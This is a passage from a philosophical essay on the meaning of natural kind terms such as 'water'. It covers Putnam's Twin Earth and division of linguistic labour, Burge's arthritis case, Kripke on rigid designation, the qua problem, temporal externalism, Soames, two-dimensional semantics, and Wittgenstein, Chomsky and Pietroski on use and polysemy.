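Farkas's point about intentions still holds, however, and defenders of the argument can accept it. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* lists among the argument's conditions that the twins use 'water' as a word for a natural kind but have no views about its chemistry. If Oscar had cared only about taste and appearance, his word would have covered XYZ too. But if both twins intend to talk about whatever is of the same kind as the liquid around them, they share an intention but refer to different liquids, because that intention makes the reference depend on what the liquid around them is.

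Some evidence suggests that people had intentions of this sort before modern chemistry. In the seventeenth century, Locke complained that people used 'gold' as if it stood for whatever had gold's hidden makeup. It is less clear whether such intentions were definite enough to exclude XYZ. Experiments can test whether ordinary people today share Putnam's judgement. Burge considers the judgement too obvious to need an argument, but Farkas reports meeting a number of people who did not share it.

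### What other speakers contribute

Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet he still referred to elms when he said 'elm' and to beeches when he said 'beech'. Since his concepts could not explain this difference in reference, he concluded that it must depend on other people.

Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, some people sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone with an interest in gold needs the word, but only a few need to know how to recognise the metal, because the others can consult them. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, unlike a hammer, which one person can use. He suggested that every language community has some words of this kind. 'Chair' is not one of them, and neither was 'water' before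 the rise of chemistry.

That is why the 1750 story and the elm case support different conclusions. In 1750 no expert on either planet could have told water from XYZ, so if the twins' words differed, it was because of the liquids themselves. With elms and beeches, Putnam's words differed because other speakers used them for different trees. So on Putnam's view, experts can recognise water for the rest of us, but they can also be wrong about it, and their judgement doesn't decide what 'water' covers.

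*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a case in which hidden structure plays no part. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He comes to think that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts the correction, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

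Burge now asks us to suppose that the man had grown up in a community where doctors and dictionaries use 'arthritis' for a wider range of ailments, including some outside the joints. Everything about the man himself is the same up to the moment he speaks to his doctor, including his body, his pains and the words he has heard and spoken. But in that community 'arthritis' does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word for the disease. Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is not making the mistake he makes in the actual case, because his neighbours use the word as he does.

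The man accepts the doctor's correction, which is good evidence that he meant to use 'arthritis' as other people do. Someone might object that he had a broader concept of his own from the start, and that what he told the doctor was true in his sense of the word, but then he would have had no reason to give way. The evidence would be weaker for a patient who insisted that he knew what he meant.

If Burge is right, a word's meaning can depend on facts outside the speaker without depending on the nature of the thing it refers to. A lexicographer could find out that 'arthritis' applies only to joints by studying how people use the word, but no examination of the man's thigh could show this. So an externalist need not think that we discover what words mean by investigating the things they refer to.

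### Why water would have to be H2O

Kripke and Putnam both conclude that water is H2O and could not have been anything else. Their argument relies on rigid designators, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. Richard Nixon was the president of the United States in 1970, but if Hubert Humphrey had won the election, 'the president in 1970' would have referred to Humphrey. Nobody else could have been Nixon, so 'Nixon', like 'one metre', is a rigid designator, and 'the president in 1970' is not. Rigidity concerns how we use our words to talk about other situations, not how people in those situations would talk, so milk would still not have been water even if English speakers had used the word 'water' for it.

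Putnam shows what it would be for 'water' to be rigid by comparing two theories of its meaning. Suppose that someone points to a glass and says "This is water". In the actual world the glass contains H2O, but in another possible world, W, it contains XYZ. On one theory:

- something in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in W*.

On the other theory:

- something in W is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in the actual world*.

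If the first theory were true, water would be XYZ in W. Putnam accepts the second, so he holds that the glass in W contains no water, only a liquid that people there call 'water'. The second theory requires us to compare liquids in different possible worlds, but he does not find this mysterious. We make a similar comparison when we say that a man might have been as tall as his brother actually is.

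'Water' picks out the same substance in every possible situation in which that substance exists, and so does 'H2O'. Chemists have found that the two terms pick out the same substance in the actual world. They must therefore do so in every situation in which it exists, because a thing cannot be different from itself. So "water is H2O" is necessarily true, although nobody could have known it without investigation.

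Kripke denies that water could have had a different structure. This may seem hard to accept, because it seems that water might have turned out to be something else. Kripke accepts that claim if it means only that nobody could be certain what water was before the discovery. He thinks people are tempted to believe that water really could have had a different structure because they are imagining something else that is possible. Someone could have had exactly the same evidence that early chemists had, but about a liquid that looked and tasted the same and was not H2O, and therefore was not water.

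The argument depends heavily on what counts as the same liquid. Putnam says that liquids in different possible worlds are the same if they share their important physical properties, which he takes to be a matter of microscopic structure. Someone who thinks XYZ would have been another sort of water can agree that 'water' is rigid but deny that a liquid must have the same structure to be water. Kripke considers a similar suggestion, that there might have been a form of heat other than molecular motion. He is inclined to reject it, but says that anyone who accepts it can read his claims as being about "our heat". This concession is significant because the claim that *our* water could not have been anything but H2O is compatible with there being other kinds of water. Ruling them out requires a view about the essences of substances, and philosophers dispute whether a theory of how words refer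 can supply one.

### One sample, many kinds

Suppose a child points to a duck and asks what it is, and a parent says "duck". The sample is also a bird, a vertebrate and an animal. It may be male, and it may be a tufted duck rather than a ring-necked one. If a word covers whatever is of the same kind as the sample, which of these kinds does 'duck' cover? Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin word for 'as', because the question is what the speaker is naming the sample *as*.

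The English philosopher Peter Geach noticed a similar problem about names. Someone who points at Nixon might be pointing at a man or only at a nose. Geach inferred that the speaker must have a general term in mind, such as 'man', and that this term is part of the name's meaning. Kripke replied that the general term might be false of the thing. In the Bible, Lot mistakes his angel guests for men, but he could still have given them names. Later speakers don't need to know the term either. A woman who hears her mathematician husband muttering about "Nancy" can wonder whether Nancy is a woman or a mathematical object.

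These replies help less with words for kinds. Lot's guests are the same individuals whether he thinks of them as men or as angels. But if two speakers each name a duck, one thinking of it as a duck and the other as a bird, their words cover different animals.

One reply is to add some description to the account. The speaker thinks of the sample as belonging to a species of bird, or as a kind of liquid, and the sample's nature then determines what the word covers. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who made the problem well known, adopted such a mixed theory. Putnam's account is arguably mixed already, since his relation is 'same *liquid*' rather than just 'same thing'. A description this thin changes the account little, because a speaker who thinks of water as a liquid can still be wrong about its taste, its colour and everything else that older descriptivists put into the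 meaning of the word.

But even a thin description can be false. Putnam once suggested that cats might turn out to be automata, and Kripke agreed that we would then say that cats were not animals, not that there were no cats. Yet if people had introduced the word "cat" for "this species of animal", it would in that case have named nothing. A more cautious description, such as "this kind of thing", avoids the mistake but does not settle whether the word covers cats, mammals or pets. The mixed theory therefore needs descriptions that are both true and detailed enough to pick out one kind, and it isn't obvious that early speakers always had them.

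Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, discuss two other replies. The first is that natural kinds form a single hierarchy, and the person who introduces a word only has to intend a certain level of it. 'Tiger', for example, belongs above the Sumatran tiger and below the group that includes all the big cats. Iikawa and Sasaki object that scientists also use kinds that cut across such hierarchies, such as Newtonian fluids, which belong to the classifications of both physics and chemistry.

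The other reply is that a word can refer partially to more than one thing. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word 'mass' referred partially to each of two quantities that physicists distinguished only after Einstein. Perhaps 'water' once referred partially to H2O and partially to a broader kind that would include XYZ. This is a reasonable answer to the qua problem, but as Iikawa and Sasaki point out, it gives up Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. On this view, if someone in 1750 had pointed to a glass of XYZ and said "This is water", the statement would have been neither true nor false.

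### Can later events fix what a word referred to?

To keep Putnam's verdict, Iikawa and Sasaki adopt temporal externalism, the view that later events partly determine what people's words referred to earlier. Its defenders often use the example of platinum. In the eighteenth century, people identified gold as the metal that dissolves only in aqua regia. Platinum also dissolves only in aqua regia, and chemists were then learning to distinguish it from gold. They could have chosen to call both metals 'gold'. If they had, temporal externalists claim, the word would have covered platinum even before they made that choice.

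Iikawa and Sasaki combine this idea with Stathis Psillos's theory that a word for a kind refers to whatever fits its core causal description, the one that explains the kind's other features. Being H2O, for example, explains why water is transparent and why an electric current splits it into hydrogen and oxygen. Psillos's theory has trouble with the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who believed that oxygen was the source of all acids. Nothing fits that description, so his word 'oxygen' should have referred to nothing, yet historians count him among the discoverers of oxygen. Iikawa and Sasaki therefore use later chemists' core description instead. Lavoisier's word referred to oxygen because he and modern chemists agree on some other descriptions, such as which experiments produce the gas, and because modern chemistry explains why those descriptions are true. Modern chemists must also be disposed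 to treat his word as referring to the same thing as theirs.

Reinikainen, a critic of temporal externalism, objects that later people can think they have settled what an earlier word referred to without actually settling it. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that their theory allows for such failures. For example, if Lavoisier never performed the experiment that chemists credit him with, and the one he did perform could not have produced oxygen, modern chemistry does not settle what he was talking about.

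Reinikainen also objects that later events cannot help to explain what people said earlier, because the speakers' state of mind and previous behaviour already explain it. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that we need later theories to tell whether earlier speakers succeeded in referring to anything. That is true, but it doesn't establish their conclusion. A historian may need modern astronomy to work out which comet a medieval monk saw, but modern astronomy doesn't determine which comet he saw. Their theory also implies that if a plague had killed everyone on Earth in 1751, Oscar's word 'water' would not have referred to H2O, because no later chemistry would have supplied a description. It is hard to believe that what Oscar was talking about in 1750 depended on whether anyone survived the following year.

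A simpler explanation of the platinum example is that the earlier use of 'gold' left open whether the word stood for one metal or for a group of similar metals. Chemists discovered that platinum differs from gold, and nothing they decided could have changed that. But if people's earlier intentions did not settle what 'gold' stood for, the discovery alone could not settle it either, so chemists had to choose, and they chose the narrower use.

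## Whether that nature is the meaning itself or only part of it

Kripke and Putnam hold that 'water' covers H2O and nothing else, even when the speaker has never heard of hydrogen. It is tempting to add that H2O is therefore what the word means. That doesn't follow, and philosophers who agree about Twin Earth disagree about it. Three claims are easy to run together:

- The nature of water determines what 'water' applies to.
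- What 'water' applies to is part of the word's meaning, alongside other things.
- The meaning of 'water' is just the kind of stuff it stands for.

Kripke argued only that a kind's nature determines what the word for it applies to. Salmon (2003), in *Naming, Necessity, and Beyond*, points out that Kripke treated reference and intension separately from meaning, and Soames adds that he refused to speculate about what names mean. Putnam thought a word's extension was one of several parts of its meaning. Soames thinks the meaning of a simple word such as 'water' is the kind itself, and Salmon takes a similar view.

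*Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* separates the question of what gives a word its meaning from the question of what sort of meaning it has, which philosophers often conflate here. A house's location helps to determine its price without being the price. In the same way, the liquid in the rivers might help to determine what 'water' means without being what 'water' means.

### Putnam's four-part description of a meaning

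Putnam did not try to pick out an object and call it the meaning of 'water'. He proposed instead a standard form, which he called a "normal form", for describing what any word means. For 'water' Putnam filled it in like this:

| Syntactic markers | Semantic markers | Stereotype | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| mass noun, concrete | natural kind, liquid | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, etc. | H2O (give or take impurities) |

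The syntactic markers give the word's grammar. 'Water' is a mass noun, so people ask for some water but not usually for three waters. The semantic markers are broad categories, such as 'animal' or 'period of time', that people use to classify many things and almost never have to revise. The stereotype consists of the other features that speakers conventionally associate with the kind.

Putnam's stereotypes resemble the old descriptivist definitions, but they don't have to be true of the things they describe. If someone points at a clam and asks whether it is a tiger, people will say that this person doesn't know what 'tiger' means. Speakers who teach the word feel obliged to explain that tigers look like big cats with stripes, so being striped is, in a sense, part of the meaning of 'tiger'. Yet a mutation could turn every tiger into an albino, and the stereotype would then be false. Putnam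 thinks it is much harder, though not impossible, to imagine that tigers are not animals.

Only the first three columns describe what a competent speaker knows. Putnam says he is not crediting the individual speaker, or even the whole society, with knowing that water is H2O. The entry for the Twin Earth word would differ only in having 'XYZ' in the last column. Speakers on the two planets are therefore equally competent, although their words differ in meaning.

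In the last column, Putnam means the stuff itself, not the formula. Any other phrase that picked out exactly the same stuff could replace 'H2O' without changing the description. This is why he can say, in the same paper, that "x is H2O" is wrong as a description of the meaning of 'water'. We learn nothing about the meaning from the formula if most speakers don't know it. So even on Putnam's view, the meaning of 'water' includes the water itself but not, strictly, its chemical composition.

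The practice of translators is a good reason to count the extension as part of a word's meaning. The German words 'Ulme' and 'Buche' share a stereotype, since many Germans know only that each is a large deciduous tree. But 'Ulme' means 'elm' and 'Buche' means 'beech'. Putnam says that to work out which of two ancient Greek words meant 'elm' and which meant 'beech', a translator would have to find a Greek who could tell the trees apart. If a word turned out not to apply to anything like the class of elms, the translator would give up 'elm' as a translation, whatever the word's stereotype was.

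Putnam admits that his proposal has an odd consequence. Suppose Oscar speaks both English and German but can't identify trees. He understands 'beech' and 'Buche', which have the same meaning on Putnam's account, yet he may not know that they mean the same. Leaving the extension out of the meaning, as Putnam takes Lewis to propose, is no better, because 'elm' and 'beech' as Putnam uses them would then have the same meaning while applying to different trees. He thinks every account of meaning will have some such consequence, because ordinary talk about meaning relies on assumptions that can't all be true. So he is partly recommending a way to use the word 'meaning', though one that fits how translators work.

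### Understanding 'water' before chemistry

Middlebury Prism's *What is the meaning of “meaning”?* raises the obvious objection that nobody in 1750 knew that water was H2O, so it is hard to see how H2O could have been part of the meaning of 'water' then. The objection relies on the idea that to understand a word is to know its meaning.

Putnam answers that early speakers knew only part of the meaning, which was enough to make them competent. Soames instead thinks the meaning of 'water' is water itself, which people in 1750 knew well from drinking it and washing in it. They didn't know what it was made of, but a person can know something well without knowing that, just as a child knows her grandmother without knowing anything about her grandmother's chromosomes.

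This is a good answer, but it invites the opposite complaint, that it makes understanding a word too easy. In his discussion of names, Soames says that understanding an ordinary name is just using it to refer to the same thing as other people do. He recognises that this is less plausible for kind words, where knowing the meaning seems to take more than being able to refer to the right kind. Suppose someone picks up the word 'elm' from a conversation and thinks that elms are fish. She may intend to refer to whatever the others were talking about, and she may succeed, but most people would say that she hasn't learned what 'elm' means. Putnam's semantic markers and stereotypes explain why. Someone who thinks that the kind is the whole meaning has to say that she knows what 'elm' means and lacks only some common knowledge about trees.

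### Naming a kind and stating its composition

Frege's puzzle is a problem for anyone who thinks the meaning of 'water' is just the kind it refers to, because "water is H2O" would then seem as trivial as "water is water".

Soames (2004), in *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds*, replies that naming a kind is different from stating its composition. His account covers words for kinds that people can encounter directly, such as water, gold, tigers and the colour green, but not more theoretical kinds such as photons. Like Kripke, he imagines people introducing such words from samples, but he strictly separates how a word was introduced from what it means. For example, he supposes that people introduced 'tiger' for a certain species of animal, yet he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that being an animal is part of the word's meaning.

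On this view, 'water' contributes only the kind to a sentence. A phrase such as 'substance whose molecules have two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom' contributes a complex meaning that depends on the meanings of 'hydrogen', 'two' and its other words. That meaning picks out water in every possible situation, but it isn't identical with water. "Water is H2O" and "water is water" therefore mean different things, even though both are necessarily true.

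The colour green is a clearer example. Suppose that an object is green if and only if its surface reflects light of different wavelengths in certain proportions. Suppose also that physicists find a description of the minute structure of surfaces that, in every possible situation, is true of exactly the objects that reflect light in those proportions. Reflecting light in this way and having this structure are different properties, but they are equally good candidates for what determines which objects are green. The colour can't be identical with both, and there is no reason to prefer one of them, so Soames concludes that it is identical with neither. In his view, 'green' names the colour and is not a synonym of either description.

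Soames concedes that this only removes an argument that people could know that water is H2O without investigation. Showing that they could not takes a further argument. His reply also leaves Frege's puzzle unsolved for pairs of simple words for the same kind. If 'beech' and 'Buche' each contribute only the species, then Oscar, who wonders whether a Buche is a beech, is wondering whether a beech is a beech, which he already knows.

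If Soames is right, chemists who discovered the composition of water discovered something about the thing that 'water' means. Competent speakers already knew what the word means, so the chemists did not discover that. Even on the view that ties meaning most closely to the world, the meaning of 'water' is not a chemical formula.

Philosophers also dispute whether water and H2O are the same kind at all. *Varieties of the Manifest* discusses an argument by Mark Johnston. If water is identical with H2O, then so are ice and water vapour. But things identical with the same thing are identical with each other, so ice would be identical with water vapour, which is absurd. Johnston concludes that H2O constitutes water, as chunks of matter constitute a statue, without being identical with it.

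The argument fails if "ice is H2O" isn't a statement of identity. Young people and old people are both persons, but it doesn't follow that young people are old. Soames similarly reads "ice is H2O" as the claim that whatever is ice is H2O.

Johnston's conclusion still has some support in how people talk, since "water is a liquid" sounds obviously true and "H2O is a liquid" does not. Soames (2006), in *Is H2O a Liquid, or Water a Gas?*, attributes this to an ambiguity in 'water', which can cover the substance in any state or only when it is liquid, just as 'cat' can cover lions and tigers or only house cats. Adam Sennet had suggested that 'water' has a single meaning and that context can limit it to liquid samples. Soames objects that a suitable context should then make it just as easy to say "water is a gas", which it does not.

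Even if Johnston is right about identity, Putnam could still be right about Twin Earth. *Varieties of the Manifest* describes a view on which water must have water's familiar look and feel and also consist of H2O. Neither a pink solid made of H2O nor XYZ would then be water. On that view, the hidden nature of water limits what the word covers, but the kind the word stands for is not simply H2O.

### Words for things that don't exist

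The words 'phlogiston' and 'unicorn' are a problem for the view that the meaning of a word for a kind is the kind itself. Both words are meaningful, though nobody has ever found any phlogiston or a unicorn.

In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, Segal imagines an ancient Egyptian who prays to the sun god Ra to end a heat wave. We explain the man's prayer partly by what he thinks about Ra. So his concept of Ra must have some content, and that content can't be Ra, because Ra doesn't exist. Segal thinks the same reasoning applies to concepts such as *vampire*. He concludes that we need a kind of content other than reference, and he doubts that psychologists need anything like reference for concepts such as *water* and *tiger*.

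For some names, Segal gives reference a place in psychology. An archaeologist called Lara reads about a priestess, Nefertoti, and after much research finds her remains near Luxor. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this had nothing to do with Lara's thinking about Nefertoti. But something similar seems true of kinds. A prospector who wants gold, and who takes each find to be tested, is more likely to end up with gold than with iron pyrites, and it is hard to explain this without mentioning that he was looking for gold. The cases of Ra and the vampire show that reference can't be the only kind of content, but it could still sometimes be part of it.

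Putnam's normal form easily handles words that refer to nothing. The extension column for 'unicorn' is empty, but the other columns describe a unicorn as an animal that looks like a horse with a horn. 'Unicorn' and 'phlogiston' have the same empty extension, but they differ in meaning because their markers and stereotypes differ.

Soames doesn't identify a kind with its members. A colour, for example, can remain the same colour even if quite different objects have it in another possible situation. So his view allows 'dodo' to keep its meaning after the dodo's extinction. 'Unicorn' is harder to explain, because there were never any samples to attach the word to. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke held that finding fossils of animals that matched the legend perfectly would not by itself show that there had been unicorns, since the legend might have had nothing to do with those animals. If he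 is right, there is no particular species for 'unicorn' to name.

Words such as 'unicorn' and 'phlogiston', which name no real kind, favour Putnam's view over the view that the kind is the whole of a word's meaning. Soames can say that these words get their meaning from descriptions and that 'water' does not, because his account covers only kinds that people can encounter. But a chemist in 1770 who believed in phlogiston took the word to name a real substance, and could not have found out by reflection that it was a different sort of word from 'water'. If the theory had been true, and someone had collected a jar of phlogiston, it would be strange for the word to have acquired a new sort of meaning at that moment. The simplest explanation is that both sorts of word have some descriptive content, and that words for real kinds also have a reference.

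### Weeds and pencils

A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. Mint is a weed in one garden and a crop in the next, and no botanist expects to find a structure that all weeds have in common. So a general word can have a meaning even if the things it refers to share no hidden nature.

Soames can accept this, because his account is only about words for natural kinds. But he then needs a reason for treating those words differently. *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* quotes an early sceptic, Bach, who complained that Putnam had simply assumed that a word belongs to a special semantic category because it applies to a natural kind. 'Weed' may also name what it stands for, the property of being an unwanted plant, but everyone who understands the word knows what this property is, so there is nothing left for a botanist to discover about its nature.

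Putnam thought that even 'pencil' was more like 'water' than it seems, because we could discover that the pencils around us are organisms. And if ours are ordinary pencils, he thought, organisms that pass for pencils on Twin Earth are not pencils. His judgement about these cases is plausible, but pencils, unlike water, don't have to be made of anything in particular. If manufacturers replaced the wood with plastic and the graphite with wax, the results would still be pencils, because somebody made them to write with. The fact that we could be wrong about pencils doesn't mean that their hidden structure determines what 'pencil' covers.

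### Two intensions for one word

According to two-dimensional semantics, 'water' has two intensions rather than the single meaning assumed so far. One is close to what descriptivists had in mind, and the other is close to what Kripke and Putnam had in mind. Frank Jackson and David Chalmers developed the most ambitious version of the theory, which covers all words.

The idea is easiest to see with 'I'. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* considers the sentence "I am a chess player" as spoken by Anand, a former world chess champion, and by the tennis player Serena Williams. They say different things in one sense, since each is talking about a different person, but the same thing in another. A theory that gives the sentence a single intension can account for only one of these facts.

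In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers uses two possible worlds for 'water'. The clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is H2O in the H2O-world and XYZ in the XYZ-world. Each row of the table is a supposition about which world we actually live in, and each column is a world we are describing. Each entry is the substance 'water' stands for when we describe the column's world under the row's supposition, even if that world contains none of it.

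| World we suppose to be actual | Describing the H2O-world | Describing the XYZ-world |
|---|---|---|
| H2O-world | H2O | H2O |
| XYZ-world | XYZ | XYZ |

In the top row, which is true as far as anyone knows, the liquid in our lakes is H2O. If we describe an imaginary world with XYZ in its lakes, 'water' still stands for H2O, so we should say, as Kripke and Putnam do, that those lakes contain no water.

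For the bottom row, suppose that chemists are wrong and the liquid in our own lakes has always been XYZ. Then 'water' has always stood for XYZ, and the imaginary world with H2O in its lakes contains no water.

Chalmers reads two intensions off this table. The *secondary intension* is the row for the world that is in fact actual, here the top row, which gives H2O in both columns. The *primary intension* is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the world we describe is also the one we suppose to be actual. It gives H2O for the H2O-world and XYZ for the XYZ-world. Very roughly, it picks out the clear, drinkable liquid around the speaker, whatever that turns out to be. Jackson calls the secondary intension the C-intension, for 'counterfactual', and the primary intension the A-intension, for 'actual'.

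In the corresponding table for 'H2O', all four entries would be H2O. So 'water' and 'H2O' have the same secondary intension but different primary intensions. This explains how "water is H2O" can be both necessary and informative. In a table for the whole sentence, the top row would be 'true, true' and the bottom row 'false, false'. The sentence is necessary because the top row contains only truths. But the diagonal contains a falsehood, so we can't know the sentence is true until we know which world is ours.

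The distinction between primary and secondary intensions also passes the other tests. People in 1750 had the primary intension without knowing the secondary one. Oscar and Twin Oscar seem to mean the same thing because they share a primary intension, and seem to mean different things because their secondary intensions differ. The primary intension of 'phlogiston' picks out something in a world where the theory of phlogiston is true, but nothing in ours. Chalmers says that each intension plays some of the roles philosophers want meanings to play, so there is no need to choose one as the real meaning.

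The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses similar tables but denies that they contain two kinds of meaning. He thinks the lower rows represent only what our words would have meant if the facts had been different. On his view, the meaning of 'water' is its secondary intension, and the diagonal shows how that meaning depends on the world.

### Whether speakers know the primary intension

The main objection to Jackson and Chalmers is that ordinary speakers may not have the knowledge the theory attributes to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010), the objection takes a different form for each, because they want primary intensions for different purposes.

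Jackson wants to explain how people communicate, for example how you know to pass the salt and not the sugar when someone at dinner asks for salt. He thinks you know this because there is a convention that everybody should use 'salt' for whatever meets a certain condition. This requires that nearly all speakers associate the same condition with the word, and that it is obvious to them that others do too. Critics doubt both requirements, because people may recognise the same substance in quite different ways and few know how their neighbours recognise it. The critics think that people can talk about the same thing because they belong to the same community and treat their own use of a word as open to correction by how others use it, as Burge's patient does when his doctor corrects him about arthritis. Jackson replies that the conditions need only be broadly similar.

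The condition is also hard to state. One candidate is 'the clear, odourless, drinkable liquid that mostly fills the oceans and lakes'. But water might turn out not to be clear, just as gold, in Kripke's example, might turn out not to be yellow. Haukioja (2009), in *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis*, reports that several philosophers have found such cases for every feature anyone has proposed.

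The philosopher Laura Schroeter used an example from Aristotle to show that even the word 'liquid' or 'stuff' causes trouble. Aristotle thought that earth, air, fire and water were the four basic forms of matter. If his word for water stood for a basic form of matter, it stood for nothing, since there are no such forms. It could instead have stood for a kind with a single underlying structure, but Aristotle treated his four words alike, and earth has no single structure, while fire is a process rather than a substance. But if we don't require a word to stand for any particular sort of thing, 'phlogiston' may refer after all, to something like a lack of oxygen.

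Haukioja thinks that the critics' method undermines their conclusion. They describe a way the world might turn out to be and then judge what 'water' would refer to. If these judgements are reliable, competent speakers know what 'water' would refer to in each case, even if they can't state that knowledge as a definition. Haukioja summarises it as a list of candidates in order of preference. 'Water' refers to the one structural kind that underlies the familiar features of water, if there is one. If there are several, it refers to all of them together. If there is no such structure, it refers to a kind that we identify by its function, or failing that to a process, and so on until the last option, where it refers to nothing. Speakers never learn this list, and only have to be disposed to judge cases in a way that fits it.

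Chalmers likewise denies that a primary intension has to be a definition. He claims only that someone with enough information about the appearance, composition and distribution of the liquids around us could work out which one was water without investigating further. Jackson compares this to grammar, since English speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical though few could state the rules.

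This reply works against anyone who says that speakers know nothing about what determines the reference of their words. But being able to judge cases may not amount to knowing a meaning, because the judgements may depend on beliefs about water that people learned from experience and could give up. Chalmers and Jackson answer that if new evidence justified different judgements about the same fully described cases, the word would have changed its meaning. That makes changes of meaning more common than most people suppose. People may also misjudge what they would say. Someone who is sure that 'water' would refer to XYZ if the lakes held XYZ might react differently on actually learning that they did. And for a word such as 'elm', speakers may know only the causal descriptivist's description, 'the kind that other people call "elm"'.

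Haukioja himself is not sure that what speakers know in this way is part of what their words mean. Chalmers accepts that a primary intension may vary between speakers, and even between two uses of a word by the same speaker. His account allows this because it describes what a particular person could work out by ideal reasoning. Jackson can't accept that much variation, because he needs something that speakers of English have in common.

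## The view that meaning is settled by use

Jackson and Chalmers think that people's judgements about what counts as water reflect a rule they know implicitly. But perhaps there is no such rule, and the meaning of "water" is just how people use the word.

This idea owes most to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, he wrote that for a large class of cases, though not for all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Early in the book he describes a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked 'five red apples'. The shopkeeper opens a drawer labelled 'apples', finds the colour sample next to 'red' on a chart, and counts to five, taking out an apple at each number. Wittgenstein thought that once we have described how the shopkeeper uses the word 'five', we don't also need to explain what it stands for. By 'use' he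 meant how people teach a word, explain it and correct one another, as well as which things they have applied it to.

### Games and gold

Wittgenstein used the word 'game' to attack the assumption that a general word needs an ideal definition. Chess and football have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it does not win or lose. Patience has no opponent. Some games take skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein concluded that games have no single feature in common but resemble one another as members of a family do, some of whom share a nose and others a walk or a temper. He compared such a word to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres and not from one fibre that runs its whole length.

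Failing to find a definition does not prove that there isn't one. The philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This fits golf well but not ring-a-ring o' roses, which children also call a game. Wittgenstein allowed that people can draw a sharp boundary around 'game' for a special purpose, but his point was that they could use the word perfectly well before anyone drew one.

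Even if Wittgenstein was right about games, 'gold' may work differently. Putnam agreed that lemons need not share any observable feature, but he thought they shared a hidden one. Wittgenstein told his readers to look and see whether all games have something in common. This works for games, because nobody expects chess and football to have an internal structure that would change how we classify them. Looking is not enough to classify lumps of yellow metal, because their internal structures may differ even if they look the same.

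Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, discussed gold in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes all the chemical tests for it, but emits a new sort of radiation. Waismann thought existing usage did not settle whether this substance was gold, because nobody had ever needed to settle it. He called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. 'Pink' is vague because people hesitate over actual shades, and a stricter rule could remove the hesitation. People may never hesitate over actual gold, but no rule could cover every possible discovery.

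Putnam would say that the question has an answer, which depends on whether the radiating metal has the same nature as ordinary gold. But a metal's nature can match gold's in one respect and differ in another. Gold-198, a real case close to Waismann's, is radioactive and has one more neutron than ordinary gold, and chemists count it as gold because it has the same atomic number. Whether they discovered that it was gold or decided to call it gold depends on whether earlier speakers already used the word in a way that made atomic number matter more than the number of neutrons.

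### Tea and tap water

The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what people call 'water' depends on more than its composition. Pietroski defends Chomsky's argument, which involves three cups, in *Semantic Internalism*. The first cup contains tap water until somebody dips a tea bag into it, and then it contains tea. The second is filled from a tap connected to a reservoir into which the suppliers have put tea, perhaps as a new kind of purifier. This cup contains water, even if a chemist could not tell its contents from those of the first. The third starts with pure H2O and contains tea once a tea bag has been in it, although it may have a higher concentration of H2O than river water. Ordinary tea does contain proportionally more H2O than the water from Pietroski's own well.

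Putnam's entry for the extension of 'water' was "H2O (give or take impurities)", and the two cups are a problem for the qualification in brackets. Tea is an impurity in the second cup but not in the first. The cups differ in where the tea came from and what it is for, and no analysis of the liquid would reveal either.

An externalist can reply that all three cups contain water. People who call a drink 'tea' would agree that it is mostly water, and Chomsky accepts that milk and human beings are, in a sense, mostly water. But if you ask someone who is drinking tea whether they are drinking water, they will probably say no. So at least one ordinary use of 'water' requires more than the right composition.

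The right composition may still be necessary for being water. All three cups contain H2O with very little else, so the example shows at most that some H2O does not count as water. Chomsky's defenders need another argument to show that a liquid without any H2O could count as water, which Putnam denied when he discussed XYZ.

### One word with several senses

Pietroski argues that 'water' is polysemous, meaning it has several related senses. In *Polysemy and Philosophy*, Liu (2025) distinguishes this from 'bank', where two unrelated meanings happen to share a form. 'Chicken' is polysemous because it can stand for the bird or its meat. So is 'door', which can stand for the opening people walk through or the wooden object that fills it.

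According to Pietroski, speakers sometimes use 'water' as they use 'glue', for anything that does a certain job or has a certain look, and sometimes for a substance with a certain structure. If someone tells a story in which atomic structure matters, the second sense comes to mind, and then it is false to call XYZ 'water', though in another setting it might be true. Pietroski thinks that Putnam's essay was itself such a story, and that Putnam was wrong to conclude that the word could never apply to XYZ.

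Pietroski supports this by imagining a planet where all the mud happens to have the same molecular structure. Scientists there discover the structure and begin to use 'mud' for whatever has it. But they grew up using the word as we do, and he sees no reason why they could not also use it for the varied stuff we call mud. If he is right, a shared structure in the local samples restricts what a word covers only if speakers use the word in a way that makes that structure matter.

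Chomsky goes further and thinks that words do not refer to things at all, although speakers use words to refer. In one of his examples, which Liu discusses, London might be so unhappy, ugly and polluted that people should destroy it and rebuild it a hundred miles away. A population can be unhappy and air can be polluted, but it is hard to think of one thing that could be both and also survive the move. Similarly, a book can be interesting and weigh two kilos, though the story weighs nothing. Pietroski suggests that the meaning of 'book' is more like an instruction to fetch a concept from a place in memory where the speaker stores several.

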